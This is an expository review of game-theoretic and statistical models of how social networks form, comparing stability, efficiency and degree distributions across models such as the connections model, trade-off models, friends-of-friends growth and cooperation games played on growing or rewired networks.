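In a three-player example from Jackson and Wolinsky, the two players on each link bargain so that both gain equally from it. The player at the centre of a star then collects δ²/3 from each of the other two, the leaves. With δ = 0.5 and c = 0.3, a leaf earns about 0.37 after this payment. If the leaves link to each other, they no longer owe the centre anything and earn 0.4 each. They therefore form the link, even though the star gives the three players a higher total (1.3 instead of 1.2).

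Better bargaining rules cannot always prevent this. Jackson and Wolinsky proved that, with three or more players, no rule for dividing payoffs guarantees that at least one efficient network is stable if the rule treats players in the same position alike and does not move money between unconnected groups. Suppose that two linked players produce 1, three players with two links produce 1.1, and three players with three links produce 1. Two linked players get 0.5 each, so the middle player in the two-link network must also get at least 0.5, or they would cut a link. This leaves at most 0.3 for each of the other two, who can get a third each by linking to each other, even though that lowers the total to 1.

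*Structural holes in social networks* (Goyal and Vega-Redondo, 2005) presents a model in which players who connect others take a share of what those others produce together. Players then form links partly to become intermediaries and partly to avoid paying them. The result is still a star, whose centre acts as the intermediary for everyone. Unlike the centre of the star in the basic connections model, this centre is paid for connecting others.

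### What players know and what they want

Miller and Knowles objected that newcomers would need to know too much to follow preferential attachment. The connections model appears even more demanding, because a player must work out how each link would change its distance to everyone else. Jackson and Wolinsky suggest a version in which players benefit only from others within a certain distance. If the limit is two links, a player needs to know only its possible partners and their partners, and the cost boundaries in the table still hold.

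Players may also misjudge the benefits of a link. *The formation of networks with local spillovers and limited observability* (2016) adds random noise to their decisions, partly to represent mistakes about the value of another player's information. It also assumes that only immediate neighbours matter to a player. Other models instead give players foresight, so a player may decide against a new link if it expects the link to prompt others to cut theirs. Jackson considers such foresight plausible in small groups whose members know one another well, but not in large networks.

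In evolutionary game simulations, players copy or inherit strategies rather than calculate. *Evolutionarily stable networks* (Bayer, 2023) applies the same idea to linking, treating it as an inherited trait that spreads if it increases reproductive success. If individuals are more likely to meet others with the same trait, evolution favours some concern for other people's payoffs. In a game where players pay for links to share information, a weak tendency to meet similar others leads players to link to whoever is worst off, and everyone ends up with the same number of links. If the tendency is strong, unequal networks such as stars with several centres can persist. The hubs in these networks are benefactors who pay for many links to others and receive none, whereas hubs formed by preferential attachment receive nearly all their links from newcomers.

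### Choosing partners and actions together

So far the players have chosen only their links. Two further models combine this choice with a coordination game, in which players do best when they choose the same action as their partners. They reach different conclusions about the actions that players end up choosing. Suppose the payoffs before link costs are:

| Payoff to the row player | Other plays A | Other plays B |
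|---|---|---|
| Play A | 4 | 3 |
| Play B | 0 | 5 |

Everyone is better off if all play B, so B is the efficient action. But A is safer, because against a partner equally likely to play either action, A earns 3.5 on average and B earns 2.5. Game theorists call A the risk-dominant action.

In a well-mixed population where players usually choose the best reply but sometimes make mistakes, the risk-dominant action prevails in the long run. In this example, B is the best reply only if more than two thirds of the others play it. Moving everyone from A to B therefore takes many more simultaneous mistakes than moving them back.

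A fixed network can change this. Watts and Jackson (2001), in *On the Formation of Interaction Networks in Social Coordination Games*, first consider four players with fixed links and a different game, in which A is both safer and better. In the complete network, it takes three mistakes to move everyone from A to B but only one to move them back. In a star, a single mistake by the centre can move everyone to B, because the leaves respond only to the centre. Both outcomes then have a lasting chance of occurring. Similarly, Pinheiro and Hartmann found that when hubs were very large, their initial strategies often decided the outcome.

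In *Network formation and social coordination*, Goyal and Vega-Redondo (2005) let players choose both their partners and their action, and the player who makes a link pays for it. Everyone ends up playing the risk-dominant action if links cost less than a threshold, and the efficient action if they cost more. An earlier version, *Learning, Network Formation and Coordination* (2000), reports that the equilibrium networks are either complete or stars.

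A simplified calculation shows why higher costs can help the efficient action. Suppose a player has only the links it pays for, and each link costs 1. A player who chooses A makes a profit of 3 on each partner who plays A and 2 on each who plays B, so it links to everyone. A player who chooses B links only to others who play B, making a profit of 4 on each. B is the better choice only if more than 60 per cent of the others play it.

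If a link costs 3.5, a player who chooses A makes only 0.5 on each partner who also plays A, and would lose money on partners who play B. A player who chooses B still makes 1.5 on each partner who plays B. Choosing B now earns more than choosing A once more than a quarter of the other players choose B. A's main advantage is that it does fairly well against people who play B, and expensive links remove this advantage because players no longer link to people who choose differently.

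In Watts and Jackson's 2002 model, both players must agree to a link and both pay for it. Players change one thing at a time, either a link or their action. Several outcomes can then persist in the long run, including some in which players coordinate on an action that is neither efficient nor risk-dominant.

Suppose both sides now pay 3.5 per link in the game in the table, and everyone plays A. If one player switches to B by mistake, its partners each lose 0.5 on their link to it, so they cut the link unless the player switches back first. If a second player makes the same mistake and also loses its partners, the two can link to each other and earn 1.5 each. Further mistakes can enlarge this group of B players one at a time.

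But a population that plays B can move to A in the same way. Two players who switch to A by mistake and lose their partners can link to each other and earn 0.5 each. Both would be better off returning to B and their old partners, but neither will move first, because a player who switches to B while its only partner plays A loses 3.5, and one who cuts the link first earns nothing. Changing the population's action no longer requires a large share of players to make mistakes at once, so the better action loses much of its advantage.

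Watts and Jackson contrast their results with models in which people choose a place to live and interact with whoever lives there. Someone who moves can replace all their partners and adopt a new action at once, and in these models the population reaches the efficient action. Players in Goyal and Vega-Redondo's model can also choose their links and action together. They report that their findings hold when the link-formation process or the form of the link costs changes. This suggests that the difference between their model and Watts and Jackson's depends less on who pays for links than on whether a player can change its links and its action in one move.

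### How a network forms and why

Economists often complain that models such as preferential attachment show how a network could arise but not why anyone would want its links. Jackson's survey contrasts simulations that add and delete links by a fixed rule with models of incentives, whose purpose is "to see which networks form and why". Lichter, Griffin and Friesz (2018), in *The Calculation and Simulation of the Price of Anarchy for Network Formation Games*, argue that links in small organisations result from deliberate choices rather than chance. Only a model with incentives can predict what happens when incentives change. For instance, the connections model can predict which links players would cut if a tax doubled the cost of every link, but preferential attachment cannot, because it does not include link costs.

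The usual reply is that the economists' networks do not look like real ones. Carvalho and Iori (2008), in *Socioeconomic Networks with Long-Range Interactions*, point out that equilibrium networks are often very simple, such as complete networks, stars or interlinked stars. They blame the assumption that all players have the same payoffs, which economists make to solve the models. A star has a hub but no players of intermediate degree, whereas scale-free networks have players of every degree from the lowest to the highest.

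Carvalho and Iori try to combine the two approaches. In their model, newcomers join one at a time and link to existing players with probability proportional to those players' payoffs in the connections model. Links are free. If newcomers always chose the player with the highest payoff, they would build a star, but they choose randomly because their information is limited. When δ is close to zero, only direct partners matter, so payoffs are proportional to degree and the model becomes ordinary preferential attachment. When δ = 1, all existing players are equally attractive, and very large hubs disappear.

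Carvalho and Iori also found that scale-free networks give players a higher average payoff than ordinary random graphs, and suggest that this may be why scale-free networks are so common. But a high average does not show that players would form or keep such a network. If links were free, as Carvalho and Iori assume, and δ were between 0 and 1, every pair of players in the connections model would want to link. If players could form only the minimum number of links needed to connect everyone, a star would give them a higher average payoff than any scale-free network.

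Other models combine choice and chance. Jackson mentions one in which players decide how much effort to put into making contacts, and more effort makes links more likely but doesn't guarantee them. *Strategic Random Networks* connects the economic theory to a family of random graphs that can have any degree distribution. It also studies how small changes in costs and benefits can transform the whole network.

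A model of choice can reproduce any list of degrees if the researcher is free to choose the payoffs. Lichter and colleagues describe a game in which each player has an ideal number of partners and loses more the further its degree is from that ideal. Any network in which all players have their ideal degree is then pairwise stable. To make a preferential attachment graph stable, a researcher could give half of the players an ideal of two links and a handful an ideal of more than a hundred. But the researcher would have chosen these numbers directly, as in the configuration model, and would still have to explain why some people want fifty times as many partners as others. Costs that depend on something observable, such as how far apart two people live, are less open to this objection because researchers can measure them without knowing anyone's degree.

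## Whether costly link choice can produce highly unequal degrees

Distance is one cost that researchers can measure. In 2002, three computer scientists proposed a model of the Internet in which each newcomer chooses a partner by weighing how near it is and how well placed it is in the network. Later work derived preferential attachment from a similar choice. In these models, however, only newcomers choose, and hubs accept them all. When both sides can make and cut links, the evidence that scale-free networks form comes from simulations, and the results depend on the starting network.

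### Nearby or central

In the model of Fabrikant, Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou (2002), in *Heuristically Optimized Trade-offs*, players arrive one at a time at random points in a square with sides of length 1. Newcomer i makes a single link, to the player j with the lowest value of

α·d(i,j) + h(j),

where d(i,j) is the straight-line distance between them and h(j) is the number of links from j to the first player, who serves as the centre. Plus' *Network news* compares such a newcomer to a railway builder who would like to reach a big city but settles for a medium-sized town because the line is cheaper.

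The outcome depends on α, the weight on distance. If α is below 1/√2 (about 0.71), the network is a star, because no two points in the square are more than √2 apart, so a link to the centre costs less than 1, while a link to anyone else costs at least 1. If α is of the order of √n or more, where n is the number of players, newcomers mostly link to someone nearby, and large hubs are extremely rare. For α from 4 to values well below √n, Fabrikant and colleagues reported a power-law degree distribution.

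*Degree distribution of the FKP network model* (Berger, Bollobás and colleagues, 2007) showed that the model's degree distribution is not the usual kind of power law. In the most interesting part of the middle range, almost all players have one link, and the largest degrees are bunched near the maximum.

Many players have only one link because newcomers do better by linking to those players' partners. Suppose α = 10 and player j is 0.05 away from its partner g. A newcomer who links to g instead of j goes at most 0.05 further, which adds at most 0.5 to its cost, and ends up one link closer to the centre, which subtracts 1. So nobody links to j. The same is true of every player within 0.1 of its partner, and as the square fills up, nearly all newcomers are this close to their partners. The model therefore produces very unequal degrees, but few players with degrees between those of the hubs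 and the leaves.

### Preferential attachment from a trade-off

*Competition-Induced Preferential Attachment*, by Berger, Borgs and colleagues, obtained a proper power law by changing how distance counts. Players arrive at random points on a line with the centre at its left end. Each newcomer links to the player on its left that minimises α times the number of players passed over plus the number of links from that player to the centre. If there is a tie, it chooses the nearer player.

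Suppose α = 1/3. Passing over two of a player's followers to link to that player costs 2/3 and shortens the path to the centre by one link, so it is worthwhile. Passing over three costs 1, which cancels the saving. A player with no followers gets a new link only if the next arrival lands in the gap directly to its right. Its first follower splits this gap in two, and its second brings the number of gaps to three. The next arrival is equally likely to take any place in the order, so the player's chance of a new link is proportional to its number of gaps, which equals its degree.

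Once the player has a third follower, the follower furthest from the player starts to attract newcomers of its own, and the player's chance of attracting the next newcomer stops rising. In general, the chance stops rising at a degree of A, which is 1/α rounded up. Newcomers thus follow preferential attachment up to this limit, although they consider only their costs, not anyone's degree.

The degree distribution is a power law with exponent 2 up to A and falls off exponentially above it. With α = 0.01, so that A = 100, the formulas imply that about 19 in every 10,000 players in a large network have 100 links or more, compared with about two under ordinary preferential attachment with one link per newcomer. Fewer than one in 10,000 has 500 links, and about 90 per cent have only one. If α is 1 or more, a newcomer gains nothing by passing over anybody, so each newcomer links to the player on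 its left and no large hubs form. If α is so small that A exceeds the population, everybody links to the centre.

The same five researchers, including D'Souza and Borgs, published a fuller account in *Emergence of Tempered Preferential Attachment from Optimization* (2007). They call the upper limit "saturation" and the condition a player must meet before it attracts any links "viability". Letting the two vary independently produced a wider range of power laws with exponential cutoffs, which fitted data from social, biological, physical and technological networks very well. Ordinary preferential attachment is the special case in which every player is viable at once and no player saturates. Work on such limits continues, for example in *The diverse and fair structures of growth with scale-free saturations* (2025).

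This derivation gives newcomers a reason to want a link to a hub, which the random walks and copying rules lacked, but it gives the hub no reason to accept. Each newcomer needs exactly one link and chooses once, and players neither gain nor lose by receiving links. Saturation comes from the newcomers' costs rather than a hub's limited time, and a saturated hub keeps receiving links at the same rate as any other.

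*Activity constraints and the emergence of non-scale-free networks* examines hip-hop and academia, and compares two ways of limiting hubs. Under its threshold rule, a player's attractiveness stops rising at some degree φ, as in the trade-off model. Under its dropout rule, players with φ links accept no more, so nobody's degree can exceed φ. We would expect something closer to dropout if hubs bear the cost of their links, at least if each further link costs more than the last. Anyone simulating hubs with 200 links would then need to justify a φ of at least 200.

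### Strangers and friends of friends

Jackson and Rogers (2007), in *Meeting Strangers and Friends of Friends*, explain unequal degrees by how people meet. A newcomer meets some players at random, then meets some of the players they have linked to, and links to those it finds worthwhile. Let r be the ratio of links made through random meetings to links made through friends of friends, and m the number of links each newcomer makes. Links are directed, and the model concerns the number d that a player has received.

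When there are t players, random meetings bring player i an expected mr/((1 + r)t) links from the next newcomer. Friends of friends bring it d/((1 + r)t), because a link followed at random leads to i with probability d/(mt). In total,

dd/dt = (d + rm)/((1 + r)t),

where the first d on the left means "change in". Solving this as for preferential attachment gives the share of players who have received more than d links:

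(rm/(d + rm))^(1 + r).

For large d this is a power law, and the corresponding degree distribution has exponent 2 + r. At low d the curve bends away from it. The earlier working paper, *Search in the Formation of Large Networks*, reports the same bend in observed networks. With m = 2 and 10,000 players, the formula gives:

| Ratio r | Exponent | Players with over 20 received links | Players with over 100 |
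|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 104 | 10 |
| 1 | 3 | 83 | 4 |
| 5 | 7 | 14 | 0 |
| All random | None (exponential) | 0 or 1 | 0 |

Jackson and Rogers fitted the model to six networks. The ratio was roughly 0.6 for web pages and for citations between papers, and about 5 for co-authors and for ham radio operators. For friendships in a prison and romances in a high school, it was so large that the links were practically random. By these estimates, the model produces the hubs of a typical simulation for web links and citations, which cost almost nothing to make, but not for the close relationships in the sample. However, Jackson and Rogers inferred the ratios from the degrees and had no records of who introduced whom.

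The model also produces short distances and high clustering, since a newcomer who links to both a player and that player's friend completes a triangle. *Uncovering the role of elementary processes in network evolution* likewise finds that adding random attachment to preferential attachment makes degrees more equal.

Linking to friends of friends produces exact preferential attachment here because newcomers follow only the links that a player made itself, and every player made the same number. The one-step walk studied by Saramäki and Kaski lacks this feature. *Random friendship trees* (Addario-Berry and colleagues, 2026) proves that if each newcomer makes one link using that walk, all but at most n^(9/10) of the n players in a large network very probably have a single link.

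Costs enter the model only through the chance that a meeting leads to a link. If a higher cost reduces that chance by the same proportion for every meeting, players have fewer links, but r and the exponent do not change. The graph can therefore remain scale-free when links are costly, but this assumes that a player with 200 links is as willing to accept another as a player with two.

### Attaching to well-placed players

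In the growth model of Carvalho and Iori, newcomers favour players with high payoffs in the connections model. The network follows preferential attachment at low δ and has no large hubs at δ = 1, but it does not change steadily between the two. In simulations with 100,000 players and one link per newcomer, it first became more like a star as δ rose to about 0.15, with shorter paths and a more dominant centre. When newcomers made two or five links each, the power law broke down at lower values of δ than with one.

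The power law therefore depends on newcomers giving little weight to indirect partners, although in the connections model these partners are the only reason a hub forms. The more weight newcomers give them, the less the network resembles the standard scale-free graph.

The absence of link costs in this model matters less for the newcomer's choice than one might think. A newcomer who links to player j gets δ from j, plus δ times everything j gets from others. In the five-player star with δ = 0.5, a link to the centre is therefore worth 0.5 × (1 + 2) = 1.5 and a link to a leaf 0.5 × (1 + 1.25) = 1.125. Any link cost reduces both by the same amount. (If newcomers looked at payoffs after costs instead, they would prefer the leaves at c = 0.4, because the centre then earns less than a leaf.)

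The cost matters more to the player who receives the link. A newcomer with no other partners gives that player a benefit of δ at a cost of c, however many links the player already has. Players who can refuse links will therefore accept every such newcomer if c is below δ and none if c is above δ, so a constant cost per link does not limit hubs gradually.

Even when c is below δ, a large network grown in this way would not last if players could add links later. At δ = 0.5 and c = 0.4, two players four links apart get 0.5⁴ = 0.0625 from each other. A direct link would raise this to 0.5, so each would gain at least 0.0375 after subtracting c. Players further apart would gain more. The growth rule produces its degrees partly because it forbids new links between existing players.

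### Letting everyone revise their links

Bilò, Friedrich and colleagues (2020), in *Selfish Creation of Social Networks*, remove this restriction. Any two players can agree to a new link, and either can end it. Each player u wants to minimise

½ · Σv σ(distance from u to v without their link) + Σw (distance from u to w),

where the first sum covers u's partners and the second covers all players. The function σ gives the price of a link, which the two ends share equally. It rises at an increasing rate, so befriending a friend of a friend costs σ(2), while a link between people with no common acquaintance costs more. The most expensive link is a bridge, whose removal would split the network. It costs σ(n).

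This cost rule makes a star with three or more leaves unstable. Each leaf bears half of the cost σ(n) of its bridge to the centre. If two leaves link to each other, all three links in their triangle cost σ(2), and each leaf then bears a lower total cost for two links than it did for one.

Bilò and colleagues proved that, for every such σ, only the complete network is pairwise stable if σ(2) is below 2. Otherwise, a fan is stable, which (for an odd number of players) is a star whose leaves are also linked in pairs. They proved, also for every such σ, that no pairwise stable network has more than three bridges and that no two players in one are more than σ(2) + 2 links apart. They also found an example in which players add and cut links in an endless cycle.

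They did not prove that stable networks are scale-free. That result comes from simulations with σ(x) proportional to x^a, in which a randomly chosen player repeatedly made its best available change until nobody wanted another. Starting from a ring or a random tree, the process almost always settled down. The exponents of the fitted power laws were between 2 and 3. For comparison, Bilò and colleagues give figures for samples of three online social networks:

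| Network | Players | Average degree | Largest degree | Clustering | Largest distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, a = 2 | 3,000 | 12 | 72 | 0.42 | 8 |
| Simulated, a = 3 | 3,000 | 4 | 55 | 0.67 | 11 |
| Facebook | 4,039 | 43.7 | 1,045 | 0.62 | 8 |
| Advogato | 2,280 | 4.6 | 148 | 0.29 | 11 |
| Hamsterster | 1,348 | 9.9 | 273 | 0.54 | 6 |

The clustering and distances are realistic, but the hubs are small. The largest simulated degree is 6 or 14 times the average, compared with 24 to 32 times in the online samples. Ordinary preferential attachment with 3,000 players and an average degree of 4 would typically produce a hub with more than 100 links. The simulated degrees stop at 55 or 72, which also makes it hard to tell a power law from other slowly decaying distributions, and Bilò and colleagues relied on plots with a fitted line.

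The starting network also matters. Sparse random networks with long distances gave similar results to rings and trees, but a star led to a drastically different outcome, and a fan never changed. The same payoffs are therefore compatible with both moderately unequal degrees and a single hub linked to everyone, and which of these occurs depends on the network's history.

The hub of a fan keeps its links because cutting one would make another far more expensive. With 1,001 players and σ(x) = 18x², one of the price functions in the simulations, a hub that cuts its link to one leaf saves 36. But its link to that leaf's partner becomes a bridge, and the hub's share of that link's price rises from 36 to about 9 million. Some friendships do become harder to maintain without a mutual friend, but this function greatly exaggerates the effect, and the stability of the fan's hub depends on it.

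### Games built to produce chosen degrees

These models assume a plausible motive and derive the degrees that follow. One can also start from the degrees and always find payoffs that support them. Lichter, Griffin and Friesz (2011) prove this in *A Game Theoretic Perspective on Network Topologies*, using the game in which each player has an ideal number of partners. They get an approximate power law among 100 players by having 75 want one partner, 14 want two, and so on up to a single player who wants eight.

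In such a game, a network can be stable even if some players don't have their ideal number of partners. When Lichter and colleagues linked random pairs of players who both wanted more partners, most players got the number they wanted, but those who wanted many often fell short. In another example, five firms had about thirty stable networks, only two of which gave every firm its ideal number. Two firms that each want one more partner can't find one if they are already linked to each other and no other firm wants another partner. So knowing the players' payoffs exactly might not be enough to predict their degrees.

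One might object that people rarely have an ideal number of friends. Lichter, Friesz and Griffin (2011), in *Link Biased Strategies in Network Formation Games*, therefore give each player a separate cost for each possible partner, which is negative if the player benefits from the link. A link exists when both players benefit. A researcher can make any chosen network stable by setting the costs to −1 for both players on each of its links and to 1 everywhere else. Any other costs with the same signs would also work.

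A scale-free network that is pairwise stable in some game is therefore no evidence that people were playing that game. Nor is a power law evidence that the network grew. *Emergent scale-free networks* describes a process that can also produce a power law with a fixed number of nodes. At each step, a random node loses all its links, and these reattach elsewhere, some preferentially and some at random.

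Some games do restrict the network in ways that researchers can check. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Affiliation Networks*, Borgs, Chayes and colleagues have players organise social events. The organiser pays a fixed cost plus a cost per guest, and two players become linked if they meet often enough, whoever invited them. When links cost little, everyone ends up linked to everyone. At higher costs, equilibria exist for almost any list of degrees with a finite average, provided that not too many players have only one or two links.

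But every equilibrium in this higher-cost case has a clustering coefficient of at least one divided by the average degree. With an average degree of 4, the coefficient is at least 0.25, whereas the configuration model with preferential attachment degrees gave 0.002 to 0.003 for 10,000 players. A star with two or more leaves is impossible, because each player can have at most one partner with whom it shares no other partner. So the graphs used in cooperation simulations cannot be equilibria of this game, even though it can produce their degrees.

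### Data that could tell the mechanisms apart

The most obvious data to add to a list of degrees are the dates when links formed. *PAFit* is a statistical method for measuring preferential attachment in networks observed over time. If people gain links at a rate proportional to their degree, this is evidence for preferential attachment as a description, but many different motives could produce that pattern. The trade-off model also predicts that the rate levels off above some degree. Jackson and Rogers's model predicts that someone who has just linked to a stranger will soon link to that stranger's friends, which researchers can check without estimating r from the degrees.

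Records of refused links would show more about costs. Nobody refuses a link under preferential attachment, and nobody refuses a newcomer in the connections model with c below δ. Under the dropout rule, people with many links refuse new ones. Data from online networks where users can decline requests could show which of these models is closest to the truth. Without such records, we can't tell whether a person with two links turned down fifty others or never received an offer, and these two cases imply very different things about what a link costs.

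Link cuts can distinguish even the two kinds of designed game. People with an ideal number of partners will look for a replacement when they lose one, whereas for people who judge each partner separately, the loss has no effect on their other links. In the connections model with c above δ, players should drop partners who lead to nobody else. In Bilò and colleagues' game, players should be reluctant to cut a link if that would make another link a bridge.

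The most informative data would come from a change in costs unrelated to anyone's degree, such as a new railway line or a higher price for phone calls. If all meetings become equally less likely to lead to a link, Jackson and Rogers's model predicts a lower average degree and the same exponent among people who join afterwards. In the trade-off model of Berger, Borgs and colleagues, every newcomer would still make one link, so the average degree would stay the same, but doubling α would halve the degree at which the power law ends.

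## Networks that grow or change while the game is played

In most models of network formation, players choose their links but don't cooperate or defect, while in the cooperation simulations they cooperate or defect but don't choose their links. Santos and Pacheco, for example, finished growing their graphs, made a random half of the players cooperators, and then began the first round of play.

A hub with 200 links would have gained them gradually, while thousands of other players joined. If everyone had been playing all along, the hub's strategy would have affected its payoff, and newcomers might have sought it out or avoided it as a result. A different graph might then have formed. Even if the same graph had formed, players would have been copying one another for a long time, so their strategies would no longer be random when the last player arrived. The usual simulation instead starts the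 game on the finished graph with random strategies, so the cooperation it produces may depend on a starting point that no real population would reach.

*Evolution of Cooperation on Temporal Networks* (2016) objects that studies of cooperation on scale-free networks all assume a network that does not change over time. Poncela, Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues (2008), in *Complex cooperative networks from evolutionary preferential attachment*, ask where scale-free networks came from, supposing they are the best for cooperation. Researchers can test the objection by letting the network grow during play, then rerunning the game on the grown network with random strategies.

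### Newcomers who follow success

In 2006, Ren, Wu and colleagues, in *Interplay between evolutionary game and network structure*, grew networks of 10,000 players who played the snowdrift game. After each round of play and copying, a newcomer with a random strategy made three links. It chose player i with probability

(Mi + W) / Σj (Mj + W),

where Mi is player i's accumulated payoff in the last round and W is a constant that gives poor players a better chance.

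The payoffs were R = 1, T = 1 + r, S = 1 − r and P = 0. If a share ρ of the players cooperates, whatever their degree, players with k links earn kρ(2 − ρ) on average. The r cancels because a defector gains exactly as much from exploiting a cooperator as the cooperator loses. Average payoffs are then proportional to degree, so newcomers who follow payoffs behave much as they would under preferential attachment. By this approximation, the exponent of the degree distribution is

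γ = 3 + W/(3ρ(2 − ρ)).

The exponent is the familiar 3 when W = 0 and about 4 when W = 3 with 80 per cent cooperation. In the simulations, cooperation rose sharply until the network had about 500 players, then levelled off above its level in a well-mixed population. A larger W led to smaller hubs and less cooperation.

This result supports using the standard graph, because a growing population of snowdrift players produces nearly the same degrees. However, no payoff in this game is negative, so no player would refuse a free link.

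Poncela and colleagues used the one-parameter Prisoner's Dilemma instead. Their networks grew from three players to 1,000, and each newcomer started with a random strategy and made two links. Ten newcomers arrived between one round of play and the next, and players copied one another by the proportional rule. A newcomer linked to player i with probability

(1 − ε + ε·fi) / Σj (1 − ε + ε·fj),

where fi is player i's accumulated payoff and ε, between 0 and 1, sets how much payoffs matter. At ε = 0, newcomers choose at random. At ε = 0.99, they are almost 2,000 times as likely to choose a player who earned 20 as one who earned nothing.

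If everyone cooperated, each player's payoff would equal its degree, and a high ε would produce nearly ordinary preferential attachment. If everyone defected, nobody would earn anything, and newcomers would attach at random. Large hubs can therefore form only if some players cooperate. With b = 1.5, the networks were scale-free at high ε, while at low ε the share of players with k links fell exponentially with k. Cooperation was also highest when ε was close to 1, although a defector earns more than a cooperator with the same neighbours.

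The hubs, however, tended to defect, especially at high b, and cooperators were most common among players with an intermediate number of links. On static scale-free graphs, the hubs are the players most likely to cooperate. Growth changes this because it keeps bringing a defecting hub new players to exploit. Suppose b = 2 and two hubs, one defecting and one cooperating, each have 40 cooperating neighbours. The defecting hub earns 80 and the cooperating hub 40, so the defecting hub attracts twice as many newcomers. Half of these newcomers cooperate when they arrive, which makes up for the neighbours who have already copied the hub's defection. Players with fewer links rarely receive a newcomer, so their neighbourhoods have time to settle as they would on a static graph.

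Most newcomers who copy a defecting hub soon earn nothing and attract no links of their own. A newcomer who cooperates and links to two cooperators who are already linked completes a triangle, raises both their payoffs and makes their group more attractive to others. Using a rough argument, Poncela and colleagues estimate that if a player has k links, the fraction of pairs of its neighbours that are linked to each other is 2/k, or 0.5 for a player with four links and 0.1 for one with 20. This fits the pattern in their simulations. Graphs grown by ordinary preferential attachment have almost no triangles, so the game did affect the network's structure here.

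Poncela and colleagues then stopped the growth and let the players continue. For b below about 2.5, cooperation increased because cooperators took over the hubs. Above 2.5, it died out. In the usual range of b, between 1 and 2, such a population eventually looks much like the one in the static simulations. In this model, the objection therefore matters less for the final level of cooperation than for who cooperates while the network is growing.

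### The same network with random strategies

A second growth model gave a much less favourable result for static networks. Poncela, Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues (2009), in *Evolutionary game dynamics in a growing structured population*, used the donation game and again grew networks from three players to 1,000, with each newcomer making two links. A newcomer chose player j with probability proportional to exp(απj), where πj is j's accumulated payoff. With α = 0.1, a lead of 20 in payoff makes a player about seven times as likely to get the link, and a lead of 100 makes it about 22,000 times as likely, so a few players become enormous hubs. In a test where every game gave the same payoff and α was 1, two of the three founders ended up linked to almost everyone, and more than 99.9 per cent of players had only two links.

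While the networks grew, cooperation reached fairly high levels. It declined after growth stopped, and 10,000 rounds later it was above 50 per cent only if cooperating was very profitable. Poncela and colleagues then took the fully grown networks, randomly assigned each strategy to half of the players, and ran the game for another 10,000 rounds, after which hardly any cooperation remained. The links were the same, so cooperation during growth must have depended on how the strategies were arranged and on the continuing arrival of newcomers.

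A calculation for the first few rounds shows why growth can help cooperators. Suppose that the three founders all cooperate and ten newcomers arrive before anyone reconsiders their strategy. The newcomers bring 20 links, so each founder gets about 6.7, half from cooperators. A founder then earns about 5.3b − 8.7c, where b is the benefit and c the cost of cooperating. This is more than the 2b that a defecting newcomer earns from its two links if b/c is above 2.6. With b = 4 and c = 1, for example, the founder earns 12.7 and the defector 8, so newcomers are more likely to copy the founder than the reverse.

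With α = 1, cooperation could be high even when payoffs had no influence on copying, so cooperators in those runs must have benefited from attracting newcomers.

The two growth models differ in several ways:

| | 2008 model | 2009 model |
|---|---|---|
| Game | One-parameter Prisoner's Dilemma | Donation game |
| Attraction of newcomers | Rises linearly with payoff | Rises exponentially with payoff |
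| Copying a player who earns less | Never | Sometimes |
| Cooperation after growth stops | Rises for b below about 2.5, otherwise dies out | Falls |

Poncela and colleagues attribute the different outcomes after growth to the copying rules. Under the proportional rule of 2008, a cooperating hub that earns more than all its neighbours never switches. Under the Fermi rule of 2009, it sometimes copies a neighbour that earns less. If payoffs influence copying with strength 0.1, a hub that compares itself with a defector earning 100 less has about one chance in 22,000 of switching. Over 10,000 such comparisons, the chance of at least one switch is more than one in three. Cooperation in these networks depends heavily on the largest hubs and their neighbours, so a single hub's switch to defection can greatly reduce it.

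This explanation is plausible, especially since Roca and colleagues had found that copying rules can reverse the effect of a lattice. But the other differences between the models could matter too. A cooperating hub loses nothing to defectors in the 2008 game but loses c to each of them in the 2009 game, and the 2009 networks have a few much larger hubs. Nobody can tell from these two models alone how much of the difference in results is due to copying.

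The game only weakly influenced the degree distributions in the 2009 model. A researcher could therefore infer little from the final degrees about the strategies players used while the network grew, although those strategies strongly affected cooperation. In both models, as in ordinary preferential attachment, links are free and players can neither refuse nor cut them. A cooperator in the 2009 model must therefore accept links with defectors, each of which reduces its payoff by c in every round.

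### Players who change partners

Other models keep the number of players fixed and let them replace their partners. Perc and Szolnoki date this line of work to a 2001 model by Zimmermann and colleagues and a 2002 model by Ebel and Bornholdt. They warn that modelers can easily choose rules that predetermine the result. For example, if cooperators link only to cooperators and defectors only to defectors, cooperation unsurprisingly spreads.

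Ebel and Bornholdt, in *Evolutionary games and the emergence of complex networks*, gave 500 players random links and had them play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which they remembered their partner's last move. Occasionally, a player tried a random new partner. If this raised its average payoff, it kept the new partner and dropped the one from whom it earned the least. The population settled into a state in which nobody could gain by changing strategy or partners, and most players used tit for tat, which begins by cooperating and then repeats the partner's last move.

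Ebel and Bornholdt then repeatedly disturbed this state by changing one player's strategy and letting the others respond. The degrees became much more unequal, with a variance up to 20 times that of the original random network. For intermediate temptations, the degree distribution resembled a power law. Players in this model do not seek partners with many links, so it provides an alternative to preferential attachment. Clustering was close to that of a configuration model with the same degrees, but in some cases players with many links were more likely to be neighbours than under random pairing. The model does not show that hubs would agree to their links, because only the player who starts a link decides whether to keep it.

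In the 2006 rewiring model of Santos and colleagues, 1,000 players begin with 30 random links each. Cooperators and defectors are both satisfied with a partner who cooperates and dissatisfied with one who defects. If A is dissatisfied with B, but B is satisfied with A, their payoffs determine the chance that A moves the link from B to a random neighbour of B. With the parameters in the main simulations, a dissatisfied player who earns 30 less than its partner still moves the link with probability 0.46. If both defect, one of them keeps the link and redirects it to a neighbour of the other.

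Cooperation depended on W, the number of link updates for each strategy update (unrelated to the constant in Ren's model). In a donation game with a benefit of twice the cost, cooperators died out when W was low and took over the whole population when W was above about 4. Santos and colleagues compare this with a rule for static networks under weak selection, where payoffs have only a small influence on copying. That rule requires the benefit-to-cost ratio to exceed the average degree, which was 30 here. The critical value of W rose with the average degree, since players with more links have more bad partners to replace.

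Links became most unequal near the critical value of W, because only a few cooperators survived there and everyone wanted to link to them. At higher values of W, cooperators were common, so the demand for links was spread over more of them and the largest degrees fell. Hubs in this model are therefore scarce cooperators, whereas under ordinary preferential attachment they are mostly old players. The degree distribution also differs. Santos and colleagues place it between one clustered around a typical value and one with a broad tail that breaks off, so rewiring does not justify a scale-free graph with an exponent of 3.

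The rule treats cooperators and defectors alike, which avoids the most obvious version of the problem that Perc and Szolnoki warn about. But a hub still cannot refuse a defector who moves a link to it. The numbers of players and links are fixed and links cost nothing, so the model can explain how links become unevenly distributed, but not why the average player has 30 of them.

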